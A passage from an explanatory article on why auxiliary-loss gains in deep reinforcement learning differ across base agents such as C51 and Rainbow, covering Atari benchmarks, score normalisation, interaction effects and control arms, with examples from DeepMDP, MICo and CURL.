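# Reproducibility of reinforcement-learning comparisons when papers use different base agents

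## Base agents, auxiliary methods and the Atari benchmark

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Many papers propose an auxiliary method, which is an extra learning objective added to a complete existing agent, called the base agent, usually to improve how its neural network represents its input. The evidence for such a method is normally the difference between the agent's scores with and without it. Papers can report very different figures for the same method, and one reason may be that they used different base agents.

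Suppose two groups test the same auxiliary method on Atari video games, using a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a reference human. One group adds it to Categorical DQN, an agent from 2017, and the average score rises from 1.50 to 1.80. The other adds it to Rainbow, a stronger agent from later that year, and the average rises from 2.10 to 2.15. The method adds 0.30 in one paper and 0.05 in the other. Rainbow may already do most of what the method does, the Categorical DQN group may have tuned its agent more carefully with the method than without it, or the Rainbow group may have been unlucky. The scores are consistent with all three explanations. To see what evidence could distinguish them, a reader needs to know how the two agents differ, how an auxiliary method attaches to them, and what an Atari score measures.

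### From DQN to Categorical DQN

At each step an agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a reward, which may be zero. It aims for a large return, which is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ (typically 0.99) for every step of delay. A value-based agent learns an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it will get if it takes action a in situation s and plays well from then on. It mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. The agent isn't given correct values of Q, so it relies on a consistency condition: the value of an action should equal, on average, the reward that follows plus γ times the value of the best action in the next situation.

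DQN (deep Q-network), which DeepMind researchers described in *Nature* in 2015, applies this idea with a neural network that reads the pixels of the screen and outputs one estimate per action. The agent stores its last million experiences in a replay buffer, each one recording a situation s, an action a, a reward r and the next situation s′. Every four steps it draws 32 of them at random and compares its estimate for each with a target:

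target = r + γ · max over a′ of Q_frozen(s′, a′)

loss = (target − Q(s, a))²

Q_frozen is an older copy of the network that the agent refreshes only occasionally, so that the target does not change with every update. Suppose the reward is 1 and the frozen copy's value for the best next action is 5. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. If the network's current estimate is 5.5, the loss is 0.45², about 0.20, and the update raises the estimate slightly. The agent also takes a random action a small fraction of the time to keep exploring.

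*A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) kept nearly all of DQN but changed what the network predicts. For each action, its agent, Categorical DQN (C51), outputs the probabilities of 51 fixed returns spaced evenly from −10 to 10. An action that reliably returns 2 has the same average as one that returns −6 or 10 with equal probability, so DQN should give them the same value. C51 can represent the difference, although it still chooses actions by their average.

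The update works on whole distributions. The agent takes the predicted distribution for the best next action, multiplies each of the 51 returns by γ and adds the reward. The resulting returns fall between the permitted ones, so a projection step splits each one's probability between the two nearest permitted returns, giving more to the nearer. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, for example, the return 2.0 becomes 1 + 0.99 × 2.0 = 2.98, so 55% of its probability goes to 2.8 and 45% to 3.2. Probability on returns beyond ±10 goes to the nearest end of the range. The loss is the cross-entropy −Σ m_i log p_i, where m_i is the probability that the projected target puts on return i and p_i is the network's prediction. Image classifiers use the same loss.

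Across 57 games, C51 reached a median of 178% of human performance, against 79% for DQN. C51 acts only on the mean of the distribution it predicts, so it is not obvious why predicting the whole distribution helps. Bellemare and colleagues offered several possible explanations, including that the 51 probabilities may work as a rich set of auxiliary predictions. If so, C51 and any agent built on it already have some of the benefit that an auxiliary method is supposed to bring.

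### Rainbow and its six additions

*Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined six improvements to DQN that other researchers had mostly developed separately. One is C51's distributional prediction.

| Addition | What it changes in DQN | In C51? |
|---|---|---|
| Double Q-learning | The current network picks the best next action and the frozen copy rates it, which reduces overestimates | No |
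| Prioritised replay | The agent draws experiences with large recent errors more often | No |
| Duelling network | One stream estimates how good the situation is, another how much better or worse each action is than average | No |
| Multi-step returns | The target adds up several real rewards (three in Rainbow) before it falls back on an estimate | No |
| Distributional prediction | The network predicts probabilities over 51 returns | Yes |
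| Noisy networks | Random noise with a learned strength inside the network drives exploration, in place of occasional random actions | No |

Rainbow reached a median of 223% of human performance on the same number of games. Its components interact. C51's target uses the three-step return, double Q-learning selects the action whose distribution goes into that target, and the agent uses C51's loss to set how often it replays each experience.

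Hessel and colleagues also removed the additions one at a time. Removing prioritised replay or multi-step returns hurt performance the most, and the full agent beat either reduced version in 53 of the 57 games. Removing double Q-learning made little difference to the median. They suggest this is because C51's range stops at 10 while real returns often go higher, so the agent tends to underestimate returns and leaves little overestimation for double Q-learning to correct. If so, a component that is useful in one agent can add little to another.

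Rainbow also differs from C51 in settings outside the list of six additions. *Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018), the paper for a widely used code library, compares the published configurations. C51 gathers 200,000 game frames before its first update, while Rainbow gathers only 80,000. Hessel and colleagues found that prioritised replay made this earlier start possible. The two agents also refresh their frozen copies at different intervals. The library implements C51 as one configuration of its Rainbow agent, which has only three of the six additions, so the name "Rainbow" can refer to more than one agent.

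### Auxiliary losses and gain

An auxiliary method adds a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

L = L_RL + λ · L_aux

L_RL is the base agent's own loss, such as C51's cross-entropy. L_aux measures error on the extra task, and λ sets how much that error counts. The two tasks share the network's early layers, called the encoder, which turn pixels into a more compact description of the screen. Each task has its own final layers. Training on either loss updates the encoder, so the extra task can change how the agent plays.

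A simple auxiliary task is to predict the agent's own action. The encoder processes one screen from before the action and one from after it, and a small additional output predicts which joystick move came between them. To support accurate predictions, the encoder must track whatever the player controls, such as a paddle or ship, but it can ignore scenery. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, trained a predictor of this kind in their agent Wayfarer. Its loss had a weight in the place of λ, and the encoder received corrections from both this loss and the main one. The main loss was another representation objective, and a separate network learned from the game's rewards. A better-known auxiliary task is Self-Predictive Representations (SPR), in which the agent predicts its encoder's description of future screens. Both tasks take their labels from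 the agent's own experience, so no person has to provide them.

The effect of a given λ varies with the base agent. How much the auxiliary task shapes the encoder depends on the size of its corrections relative to the main ones, and the main ones depend on the base agent's loss, which experiences it replays and how far along it is in learning. A group that carries λ = 1 over from one agent to another may therefore have changed the method.

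The gain of an auxiliary method on a base agent B is

gain(B) = score of B with the method − score of B without it

The version without the method is the control arm. The definition is meaningful only if the control arm runs in the same code and under the same conditions as the version with the method. An interaction is a difference between the gains on two base agents when everything else is equal. The gains of 0.30 and 0.05 in the invented case are not yet evidence of an interaction, because nobody has shown that everything else was equal.

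Many papers instead report percentage improvements, which can make equal absolute gains look unequal when the base agents have different control scores. For example, a method that adds 0.20 to control scores of 0.50 and 2.00 improves them by 40% and 10%, so it appears to help the weaker base agent four times as much.

### Three kinds of reproducibility

When people ask whether a gain is reproducible they may have one of three different checks in mind.

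One way to reproduce a result is to rerun the same code. Castro and colleagues had this in mind when they described a reproducible framework as one that makes it easy to regenerate published statistics. Even the same code can give a different number, because training starts from random network weights and involves random choices throughout. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. They averaged the runs in two groups of five, and the two learning curves differed enough to seem to come from different algorithms.

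A second team can try to reproduce a published score by writing new code from the paper's description. Bellemare and colleagues reported a median of 178% for C51, while Hessel and colleagues got 164% from their own implementation. Both scores support the claim that C51 is better than DQN, which scored 79%, but the 14-point difference matters a great deal when measuring the gain from an auxiliary method. If a method raised C51 to 185%, the gain would be 7 points over the published score and 21 points over the reimplementation. A group that copies its control score from an earlier paper is choosing between those two results, perhaps without noticing.

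The most demanding check is to change the conditions deliberately and see whether the conclusion still holds. In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2021) tested whether the conclusions of Hessel and colleagues held on much smaller problems: four classic control tasks and five miniature versions of Atari games. The conclusions broadly held, since combining all the additions still made the better agent overall. But distributional prediction, which had clearly helped on full Atari, sometimes lowered scores when added to DQN alone, even though neither study contained a mistake.

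Comparing gains on two base agents is a check of this last kind. If the gain is smaller on Rainbow than on C51, the C51 result may still be reproducible in the other two senses.

### Atari scores, frames and steps

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), a software interface to an emulator of the Atari 2600 console. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) describes a loop in which the agent sends one of up to 18 joystick actions, the emulator advances the game, and the ALE returns the new screen and any reward. Researchers like the ALE because it offers dozens of quite different games, none of them designed for learning algorithms.

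By convention each action repeats for four frames of the game, so one agent step uses up four frames. Papers count in both units, and the two standard benchmarks take their names from different ones:

- Atari 200M allows 200 million frames per game, which is 50 million agent steps. Rainbow and C51 both trained for this long, on 57 games.
- Atari 100k allows 100,000 agent steps per game, which is 400,000 frames, on a set of 26 games.

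The longer benchmark therefore gives an agent 500 times as much experience as the shorter one, although the ratio would appear to be 2,000 if both names were read in the same unit. The longer budget is about 38 days of playing time, and the shorter is a little under two hours. (Castro gives 38 hours for 200 million frames, which should be 38 days.) *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) compares the shorter budget to the time a person would need to become reasonably good at a game.

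An agent configured for one benchmark can be poorly suited to the other. Rainbow makes its first update after 80,000 frames, which is a trivial part of 200 million frames but a fifth of the Atari 100k budget. C51 starts updating after 200,000 frames, which is half of that budget. Researchers who wanted a fair version of Rainbow for the short benchmark had to retune it, and the result, Data-Efficient Rainbow (DER), is in effect another base agent.

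Raw game scores are not comparable across games, so papers rescale them:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Here "random" is the score of random play and "human" that of a professional games tester. Some papers multiply by 100, so that Rainbow's median of 223% is 2.23 on the plain scale. For the game Alien the usual reference scores, which *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists, are 227.8 for random play and 7,127.7 for the human. *NASDAQ* (2026), a paper on a newer Q-learning agent, gives an enhanced Rainbow 728 points on Alien after 100,000 steps. Its normalised score is

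(728 − 227.8) / (7,127.7 − 227.8) = 500.2 / 6,899.9 ≈ 0.07

or 7% of the way from random play to the human. In Breakout the same agent scored 14, where random play gets 1.7 and the human 30.5, and that comes to 0.43. Ten extra points are worth 0.35 in Breakout and about 0.001 in Alien. The human reference is just one tester's performance, so a game in which the tester did poorly can produce enormous normalised scores. Hessel and colleagues reported the median over games because a few titles, such as Atlantis, dominate the mean. Recent papers tend to prefer the interquartile mean (IQM), the average of the middle half of all run scores.

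### Rainbow and C51 in 2026

Neither agent now performs close to the best current agents. On the long benchmark, *Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2024) reported an IQM of 7.4 for its agent and 1.9 for Rainbow, using the best evaluation during training for each game. The new agent builds on Rainbow. It keeps four of Rainbow's six additions, drops double Q-learning, and replaces C51 with implicit quantile networks (IQN), which also predict a distribution of returns but without a fixed range. Much of the improvement comes from a larger image-processing network. On a subset of five games, Rainbow with only that change scored 6.3, and the full new agent scored 7.7. Wayfarer (Lintunen and Machado, October 2026) also combines Rainbow's components with IQN. Lintunen and Machado report that, on ten especially hard games, it achieves the best results of any agent learning from a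 single stream of play, and their baselines include Rainbow.

On Atari 100k, the usual value-based reference point is Bigger, Better, Faster (BBF), a 2023 agent with a large network, frequent updates and SPR as a built-in auxiliary loss. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) raised its IQM from 0.84 to 0.96 by averaging the estimates of five copies. However, *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) lists plain BBF at 1.045, higher than the improved version. Feigenbaum and colleagues had limited computing power and ran every agent at two network updates per step, while BBF does best at eight, which probably explains most of the discrepancy. Their own comparison is sound because both agents used the same setting, but comparing their improved score with the other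 paper's BBF score would make the method appear to lower performance.

Researchers still test ideas on older agents. *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses C51 on 26 games, with a budget of 5 million frames that matches neither standard benchmark. Other recent work uses newer base agents. *Short-to-Long* (2026) builds on PQN, a Q-learning agent without a replay buffer, and reports improvements on 40 of 57 games. The number of base agents keeps growing, so two papers on the same method are now less likely to use the same one.

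### Where a gap can come from

In the invented case, the gap between the papers is (1.80 − 1.50) − (2.15 − 2.10) = 0.25. Anything that raises both of a group's scores by the same amount, such as slightly easier game settings, cancels out when the group subtracts its control score. The gap can therefore come only from things that affect one arm more than the other, which leaves six candidate explanations.

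- An interaction: the method really does help C51 more than Rainbow, perhaps because multi-step returns or prioritised replay already supply what it offers.
- Bundled changes. One group may have brought in a bigger network or more frequent updates along with the auxiliary loss, and credited the loss with all of the improvement.
- Differences in code, including which of the six additions a library's "Rainbow" contains.
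- Unequal tuning. If a group tries fifty settings for the new version and takes the control arm's settings from an old paper, part of its gain is simply the search.
- The evaluation protocol, meaning the game settings, training length and scoring rules. Bellemare and colleagues had to correct C51's mean score from 1,010% to 701% because evaluation episodes in a single game, Atlantis, had run past the standard 30-minute limit.
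- Chance, since each score is an average over a handful of training runs that would come out differently if the group repeated them.

Of the possible explanations, only an interaction would reflect how the method works with the two base agents. Agreement between two papers needs as much scrutiny as a gap, because a real interaction and a difference in tuning could offset each other and leave both groups reporting a gain of 0.20.

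## How an auxiliary method's gain depends on the base agent

The same auxiliary loss can add a lot to one agent and little to another, and both results can be correct. To show this for C51 and Rainbow, a team has to run four versions in the same code and under the same conditions: each agent without the method, and each agent with it. Suppose one team did so and got the invented scores from before:

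| Base agent | Without the method | With the method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| C51 | 1.50 | 1.80 | 0.30 |
| Rainbow | 2.10 | 2.15 | 0.05 |

The interaction is the difference between the two gains:

interaction = (Rainbow with method − Rainbow) − (C51 with method − C51)

= (2.15 − 2.10) − (1.80 − 1.50) = −0.25

The negative sign means that the method adds less to Rainbow than to C51. Comparing the agents down the columns gives the same result. Rainbow leads C51 by 0.60 without the method and by 0.35 with it, a change of −0.25. The two calculations always agree because they use the same four terms in a different order. So a team can compare the method's gain on each agent, or Rainbow's lead over C51 with and without the method. Published studies sometimes measure only half of either comparison, and the reader has to find the other half elsewhere.

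The sign of the interaction between a method and its base agent can depend on whether gains are absolute or percentages. Suppose the method raises C51's score from 1.00 to 1.20 and Rainbow's from 2.00 to 2.30. The absolute gains are 0.20 and 0.30, so the interaction (Rainbow's gain minus C51's) is +0.10, and the method seems to suit Rainbow better. The percentage gains are 20% and 15%, so by that measure it seems to suit C51 better. When both gains are positive, this reversal happens whenever the ratio of Rainbow's absolute gain to C51's (here 1.5) lies between 1 and the ratio of their control scores, which are their scores without the method (here 2). Rainbow usually has a higher control score than C51, so comparisons between them are at risk of this reversal.

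Neither scale is always the right one, but a paper that reports all four scores lets the reader check both. The choice of scale doesn't matter if the method raises one agent's score and lowers the other's, because the effects go in opposite directions on either scale.

### Learning values at many discount factors

The most direct evidence on C51 and Rainbow comes from *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019), although its aim was to build an agent that discounts the future the way people and animals appear to. An ordinary agent multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, so each further step of delay reduces its value by the same proportion. Experiments on humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons suggest a hyperbolic curve instead, 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and then flattens. For example, someone who would take $1 million today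 over $1.1 million tomorrow may still prefer $1.1 million in 366 days to $1 million in 365.

Q-learning can't use this curve directly, because its targets rely on each step of delay shrinking a reward's value by the same factor. Fedus and colleagues got around this by averaging over discount factors. The average of γ^t over all γ between 0 and 1 is exactly 1/(1 + t), so a reward one step away counts for 1/2 and a reward two steps away for 1/3. An agent that learns ordinary values for many discount factors can therefore combine them, with suitable weights, into approximately hyperbolic values.

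In the Atari experiments, the network had ten sets of value outputs, one for each discount factor γ, the largest of which was 0.99. The sets shared an encoder, and each added only a thin final layer. Each set learned from the usual kind of target, but with its own γ. Small changes in γ greatly change how much distant rewards count. A reward 50 steps away keeps 61% of its value at γ = 0.99 but only 8% at γ = 0.95.

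Unlike Rainbow, the resulting agent, Hyper-Rainbow, chooses actions by the hyperbolic values, and its encoder has to support ten sets of estimates instead of one. To separate these changes, Fedus and colleagues built Multi-Rainbow, which learns all ten sets but chooses its actions with one fixed discount factor. The other nine sets can then affect play only by changing what the network learns, so they are an auxiliary task.

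Hyper-Rainbow beat Rainbow on 14 of 19 randomly selected games, with three runs per game. Multi-Rainbow did nearly as well, and its difference from Hyper-Rainbow was not significant. Fedus and colleagues concluded that the improvement came from the auxiliary task and not from hyperbolic action choice. Three runs per game could easily miss a modest difference, but the conclusion fits their theory. In that theory, hyperbolic discounting helps when an agent faces an unknown risk of dying before it can collect a reward, and Atari games have only a very limited form of that risk. In a toy problem with exactly the risk the theory describes, hyperbolic values were much closer than ordinary ones to the true values of the available paths.

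### The same task on C51 and on Rainbow

After isolating the auxiliary task, Fedus and colleagues tried it on different base agents. They used the Dopamine library's version of Rainbow, which omits double Q-learning, duelling networks and noisy networks, as *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) notes. Of Rainbow's six additions, that version has only two that C51 lacks, multi-step returns and prioritised replay, so it was practical to add each one separately to C51 with the auxiliary task (Multi-C51). They kept each base agent's default settings and used three runs per game.

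| Comparison | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-C51 against C51 | 10 | Better on 9 |
| Multi-C51 plus multi-step returns | 10 | The two combine well |
| Multi-C51 plus prioritised replay | 10 | Prioritised replay hurts on 4 |
| Multi-Rainbow against Rainbow | 60 | Higher on 39, lower on 18, equal on 3 |

On Pong, Venture, Gravitar and Zaxxon, prioritised replay lowered the scores of an agent that already had the auxiliary task. This does not mean that the auxiliary task lowered Rainbow's scores on those games. To show an interaction, one also needs to know how prioritised replay affects plain C51, and for that Fedus and colleagues relied on Hessel and colleagues. In the original Rainbow experiments, prioritised replay had been very useful overall, and useful on three of these four games (Venture was not among the games considered). A negative interaction is therefore likely, but Hessel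 and colleagues used different code and a Rainbow with all six additions, so the two results don't come from one controlled experiment.

Fedus and colleagues suspected that prioritised replay was interfering with their auxiliary method. Prioritised replay chooses experiences more often when the agent's error on them is larger, but an agent with ten sets of estimates, one for each discount factor, has ten errors per experience, and their code averaged them. For example, if the agent's error on experience A is 2.0 at the discount factor it acts on and 0.1 at each of the other nine, the average is 0.29. If its error on experience B is 0.2 at the discount factor it acts on and 0.5 at each of the others, the average is 0.47. The agent therefore replays B more often, although it could learn far more from A about how to act.

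They then tried setting the priority using only the error at the largest discount factor, which is the one the agent uses to choose actions. In the example, this would give A a much higher priority than B. Early results looked better than with averaging, but the runs were only about halfway through training at the time.

If this explanation is right, the poor combination came from a decision about how to compute replay priorities once the auxiliary task was added, and had little to do with Rainbow already supplying what the task offers. That decision doesn't arise on C51, which samples its experiences uniformly. Another team could add the same ten sets of outputs to Rainbow, compute the priorities differently, and get a different gain. Both papers would probably describe their agent as Rainbow with a multi-horizon auxiliary task.

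### How much Rainbow gained

On the full set of 60 games, the auxiliary task helped Rainbow more often than it hurt, but the final scores listed by Fedus and colleagues give a median change of only about 2%. Scores improved by more than 10% on 16 games and fell by more than 10% on nine. At the extremes, the score on Seaquest rose from 11,792 to 64,985, and the score on Private Eye fell from 21,591 to 889.

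The four games on which prioritised replay had hurt Multi-C51 all improved:

| Game | Rainbow | Multi-Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Venture | 1,612 | 1,640 |
| Gravitar | 1,293 | 1,639 |
| Zaxxon | 15,906 | 21,921 |

The auxiliary task can improve on Rainbow even in a game where prioritised replay hinders the task. The gain there might have been larger with better priorities.

The method probably gained less on Rainbow than on C51, but the evidence doesn't support a firmer conclusion. It improved results in 90% of games on C51 and 65% on Rainbow. However, the C51 figure comes from only ten games, and a random draw of ten games from the 60 Rainbow results would include at least nine improvements about 7% of the time. These percentages also don't reflect the size of each improvement, and for C51 the sizes appear only in a chart.

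C51 beats Rainbow on eight games in the same list of scores, including Breakout (254 against 124) and Seaquest (38,243 against 11,792). The auxiliary task raised Rainbow's score on seven of those eight games and left it unchanged on the other. The task may correct a problem on games where Rainbow's additions hurt performance. But chance could produce the same pattern. If Rainbow's few runs on a game happened to go badly, both C51 and Multi-Rainbow would look better by comparison.

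Percentage gains are also awkward for single games. An Ice Hockey score is a goal difference, so it can be negative. Rainbow's score rose from 2.6 to 6.3 with the method, an improvement of 142%. DQN scored −5.0 on the same game, so a method that raised its score by the same 3.7 goals would have no sensible percentage gain. A comparison across these two base agents therefore needs another scale.

### DeepMDP on C51

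Many auxiliary methods ask the network to predict what will happen next, where the multi-horizon task asks it for more values. Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, added two small prediction networks of this kind to C51. One takes the encoder's description of the current screen, together with the chosen action, and predicts the reward. The other predicts the encoder's description of the next screen. If φ(s) is the description of situation s, and R̂ and P̂ are the two predictors, the extra losses are

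reward loss = |r − R̂(φ(s), a)|

transition loss = distance between φ(s′) and P̂(φ(s), a)

If both losses are zero everywhere, the method's encoder is guaranteed never to give the same description to two situations that differ in value, at least for policies whose values change smoothly with the description. The encoder can still leave out details that don't affect play, such as the randomly varying colour of the rocks in Asteroids.

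An encoder that outputs zeros for every screen minimizes the transition loss, because the next description is then perfectly predictable, but it is useless. The reward loss discourages this solution, though sometimes slowly. In a toy task where an agent runs around a track and sees only small images, training spent a long time near the useless solution before it found a good one. Gelada and colleagues expected the problem to be worse on Atari and noted that other losses, such as the one for learning values, may help to guide training away from it. If so, the base agent's own loss helps to make the auxiliary loss work, and a base agent with a different main loss may help more or less.

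Gelada and colleagues added DeepMDP's losses to C51 and tested it on 60 games, with three runs each. They describe the improvements as nearly consistent. The result depended strongly on the design of the transition predictor. They tried one fully connected layer, two fully connected layers and a single convolutional layer (a layer that applies the same small filter across the whole image), and used the convolutional one because it did best. A team that used the method with another agent and a different predictor could get a different gain because of the predictor alone.

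They also replaced the transition loss with three alternatives: reconstructing the current screen, predicting the next screen, and predicting a description from which C51's output layers would produce the right result. All three did worse than predicting the next description. The third alternative tended to lower C51's performance, although similar losses had helped agents that use their predictions to plan ahead, so how an agent uses a prediction seems to matter as much as what it predicts.

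DeepMDP's published gain was measured on C51, and the multi-horizon results are a reason not to assume it would be the same on Rainbow. Rainbow's prioritised replay would change which experiences the two predictors learn from. A team would also have to decide whether errors in predicting rewards and descriptions should count towards an experience's priority. Both factors could help or hurt, and the C51 results don't show which.

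### MICo and the weight of the auxiliary loss

Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021), in *MICo*, cite DeepMDP as a forerunner. They did not rerun it on Rainbow, but they did test a related loss of their own on five base agents, with 60 games and five runs for each. MICo trains the encoder to place two situations close together when they lead to similar rewards. The distance U between situations x and y should satisfy

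U(x, y) = |r_x − r_y| + γ · (average of U(x′, y′))

where r_x and r_y are the rewards and x′ and y′ the situations that follow. If the rewards are 1 and 0 and the next situations are 2.0 apart on average, then with γ = 0.99 the distance should be 1 + 1.98 = 2.98. The loss computes a distance from the two encoder outputs and compares it with this target, so the network needs no extra layers. It uses every pair in a batch, which for 32 experiences means 1,024 pairs.

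Castro and colleagues added MICo to five base agents: DQN, Rainbow, QR-DQN, IQN and M-IQN. QR-DQN fixes the probabilities and learns the returns, the reverse of C51. IQN extends this to any probability. M-IQN is IQN with an extra term in each reward that depends on how strongly the agent favoured the action it took. They report a clear overall advantage from MICo on Atari, but they present the gains as charts, by game and in aggregate, without exact figures. Readers therefore can't calculate exactly how much MICo's gain differs between, say, DQN and Rainbow.

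The settings are more informative. Castro and colleagues combined the losses as

L = (1 − α) · L_RL + α · L_MICo

and used α = 0.5 for the three quantile agents (QR-DQN, IQN and M-IQN) but α = 0.01 for DQN and Rainbow. The balance between the two losses is α/(1 − α), which is 1 for the quantile agents and about 0.01 for the others. Relative to the main loss, MICo therefore counted 99 times as much on IQN as on Rainbow.

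Castro and colleagues suggest that the agents' main losses differ in scale. Suppose the MICo loss produces encoder corrections of size 1, while the main loss produces corrections of size 20 in one agent and size 1 in another. With α = 0.5, MICo accounts for about 5% of the total correction in the first agent and 50% in the second. To bring the second agent's share down to 5%, a team would have to lower α to about 0.05.

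The scale of the loss may not explain everything, though. DQN's loss measures the error in a single number and Rainbow's is a cross-entropy over 51 probabilities, yet Castro and colleagues used the same α for both. They chose the settings for each agent by trying several values of α, and of a second setting inside the distance, on six games. Either the two losses are close enough in practice for one α to suit both, or the search was too coarse to show a difference.

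"Everything else equal" is hard to apply across base agents because the auxiliary loss weight, α, can be either held fixed or tuned for each agent. Using the same α on both agents tests whether a recipe carries over unchanged, while finding the best α for each tests how much the method can offer. The two tests could give results with opposite signs. If α = 0.5 suits IQN but makes the auxiliary loss outweigh Rainbow's main loss, a fixed α would produce a large interaction between method and agent that mostly disappears once α is tuned for each agent. Most people who ask whether a method "works on Rainbow" probably want the result with tuned α, but that requires giving both control arms a comparable amount of tuning.

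A follow-up shows that a setting can sometimes transfer well. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, Kastner and colleagues, 2023) replaced MICo's distance with a measure of similarity and proved that it leads to an equivalent distance between situations. In place of the target above, the new loss uses

k(x, y) = 1 − ½|r_x − r_y| + γ · (average of k(x′, y′))

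where k is the inner product of the two encoder outputs. The experiments used the same five agents with every MICo setting unchanged, on four games with five runs each, and the scores were similar to MICo's. That is mild evidence that MICo's benefit does not hinge on one way of writing the loss. It is only mild because the researchers picked the four games by hand, as a sample of the different ways MICo had affected the original agents.

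### Rainbow's own additions as a test

As with auxiliary losses, the gain from each of Rainbow's six additions may depend on the base agent. Obando-Ceron and Castro added each one to DQN and removed each one from the full Rainbow on their nine small tasks. Training took little enough compute that they could run each agent 100 times on the four control tasks and 10 times on the miniature Atari games, compared with the usual three to five runs on full Atari.

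Distributional prediction lowered DQN's scores on some tasks, including Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-jointed pendulum, and the miniature version of Freeway. Removing it from the full Rainbow raised scores on MountainCar and the miniature Seaquest. But it seemed to be necessary on LunarLander, where the agent lands a small spacecraft, because the agents without it did badly. The claim that distributional prediction helps Rainbow is therefore incomplete without the task. The interaction between a method and a base agent can change from one game to the next, which is another reason to be careful with a gain measured on ten games.

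Obando-Ceron and Castro then replaced C51's form of distributional prediction with newer ones and repeated the experiments. QR-DQN generally improved with each of Rainbow's other additions, while the effects on IQN were mixed on the control tasks. The full Rainbow with C51 beat the QR-DQN version on the control tasks, but the QR-DQN version tended to do better on the miniature Atari games, except Freeway. They suggest that quantile predictions may help more in networks with convolutional layers, which the Atari agents had and the control agents lacked. If so, whether an addition helps depends partly on the network's architecture.

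The term that turns IQN into M-IQN is a clearer example of a method whose gain did not carry over to another base agent. On the miniature Atari games, it improved DQN but not IQN. The researchers also wanted to add it to the full Rainbow, but they could not get it to work with C51's predictions or with double Q-learning, so they had to compare against a Rainbow without either. For some pairs of methods and base agents, then, one of the four versions in the table doesn't work, and a team has to change the base agent before it can measure any gain. On the control tasks, the term lowered the scores of this reduced Rainbow but could raise those of a Rainbow built on IQN.

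### The optimiser as part of the base agent

A base agent also includes an optimiser and a loss function, which are not among the six additions. The optimiser is the rule that turns the gradient of the loss into changes to the network's weights. The original DQN used RMSProp, while Obando-Ceron and Castro used Adam, a later optimiser, throughout their small experiments. They also compared two ways of measuring the agent's error, the Huber loss and the plain squared error. DQN code usually uses the Huber loss, which is squared for small errors but grows only linearly for large ones, so that a few extreme errors don't dominate the loss.

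On every small task, DQN with Adam did much better with the squared error than with the Huber loss, and sometimes it even beat the full Rainbow. Obando-Ceron and Castro then tested this at full scale by training DQN on 60 Atari games with five runs each. Adam with the squared error overwhelmingly beat RMSProp with the Huber loss, but with RMSProp, the Huber loss tended to be better. The original DQN's designers had probably picked the right loss for their optimiser, and later users kept the loss after changing the optimiser.

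*Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* lists Adam, prioritised replay and C51's predictions among the differences between Dopamine's Rainbow and the original DQN. If one paper reports a smaller gain from an auxiliary loss on that Rainbow than another reports on the original DQN, the cause might be any of Rainbow's additions, or DQN's optimiser and loss might have been such a poor combination that almost any help would have improved its results. To find out, a team could switch DQN to Adam and the squared error, then measure the gain again.

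## Separating the auxiliary loss from the changes that come with it

An auxiliary loss may come with randomly altered images, extra network layers, more updates per step or several copies of the agent. When researchers compare the resulting agent with the plain base agent, they credit the loss with the effects of all these changes. Fedus and colleagues avoided this by building Multi-Rainbow, which kept their auxiliary task but not their new way of choosing actions. For the method CURL, other papers later did much of the work of separating the loss from the other changes, and this changed the result.

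### CURL's contrastive loss and its random crops

*CURL* (Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel, 2020) added a contrastive loss to two base agents. It used Data-Efficient Rainbow (DER) on Atari and soft actor-critic (SAC) on the DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl), a set of simulated robot tasks. SAC trains one network to choose continuous actions, such as joint forces, and others to estimate their value.

The contrastive loss trains the encoder to match two altered versions of the same image. Each update has five steps:

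1. The agent draws a batch of observations from its replay buffer. Each is a stack of consecutive frames, four on Atari and three on DMControl.
2. It crops every stack twice at random. On DMControl it cuts an 84 × 84 window from a 100 × 100 image. All frames in a stack share one window, so motion stays intact.
3. The encoder turns the first crop into a vector q, and a slowly updated copy of the encoder turns the second into a vector k.
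4. The agent computes a similarity, qᵀWk, between every q and every k in the batch, where W is a learned matrix.
5. The loss for each q is −log(exp(similarity to its own k) / sum of exp(similarity to each k)). Training on it updates the encoder and W.

With a batch of 32, each q has one right partner and 31 wrong ones. If the encoder cannot tell them apart, all the similarities are equal and the loss is log 32, about 3.47. If the right partner has a similarity of 5 and the others have 2, the right partner's softmax probability is 39% and the loss falls to 0.93. To lower the loss this way, the encoder has to represent what distinguishes one moment from another and ignore the position of the crop.

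On Atari 100k, CURL had a median human-normalised score of 0.175 against 0.161 for DER, and it did better on 19 of 26 games. The improvements on DMControl were much larger. After 100,000 steps of a task in which a simulated finger spins an object, CURL scored 767 and plain SAC 179. But CURL's version of SAC, unlike plain SAC, also learned its values and actions from cropped images. Cropping gives the agent more varied training data, so it could raise scores without any contrastive loss.

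### The control arms that CURL needs

Two changes, each present or absent, make four arms. The scores here are invented:

| Arm | Images for the main loss | Contrastive loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain base agent | Original | No | 0.20 |
| Crops only | Cropped | No | 0.32 |
| Loss only | Original | Yes, on its own crops | 0.26 |
| Both | Cropped | Yes | 0.33 |

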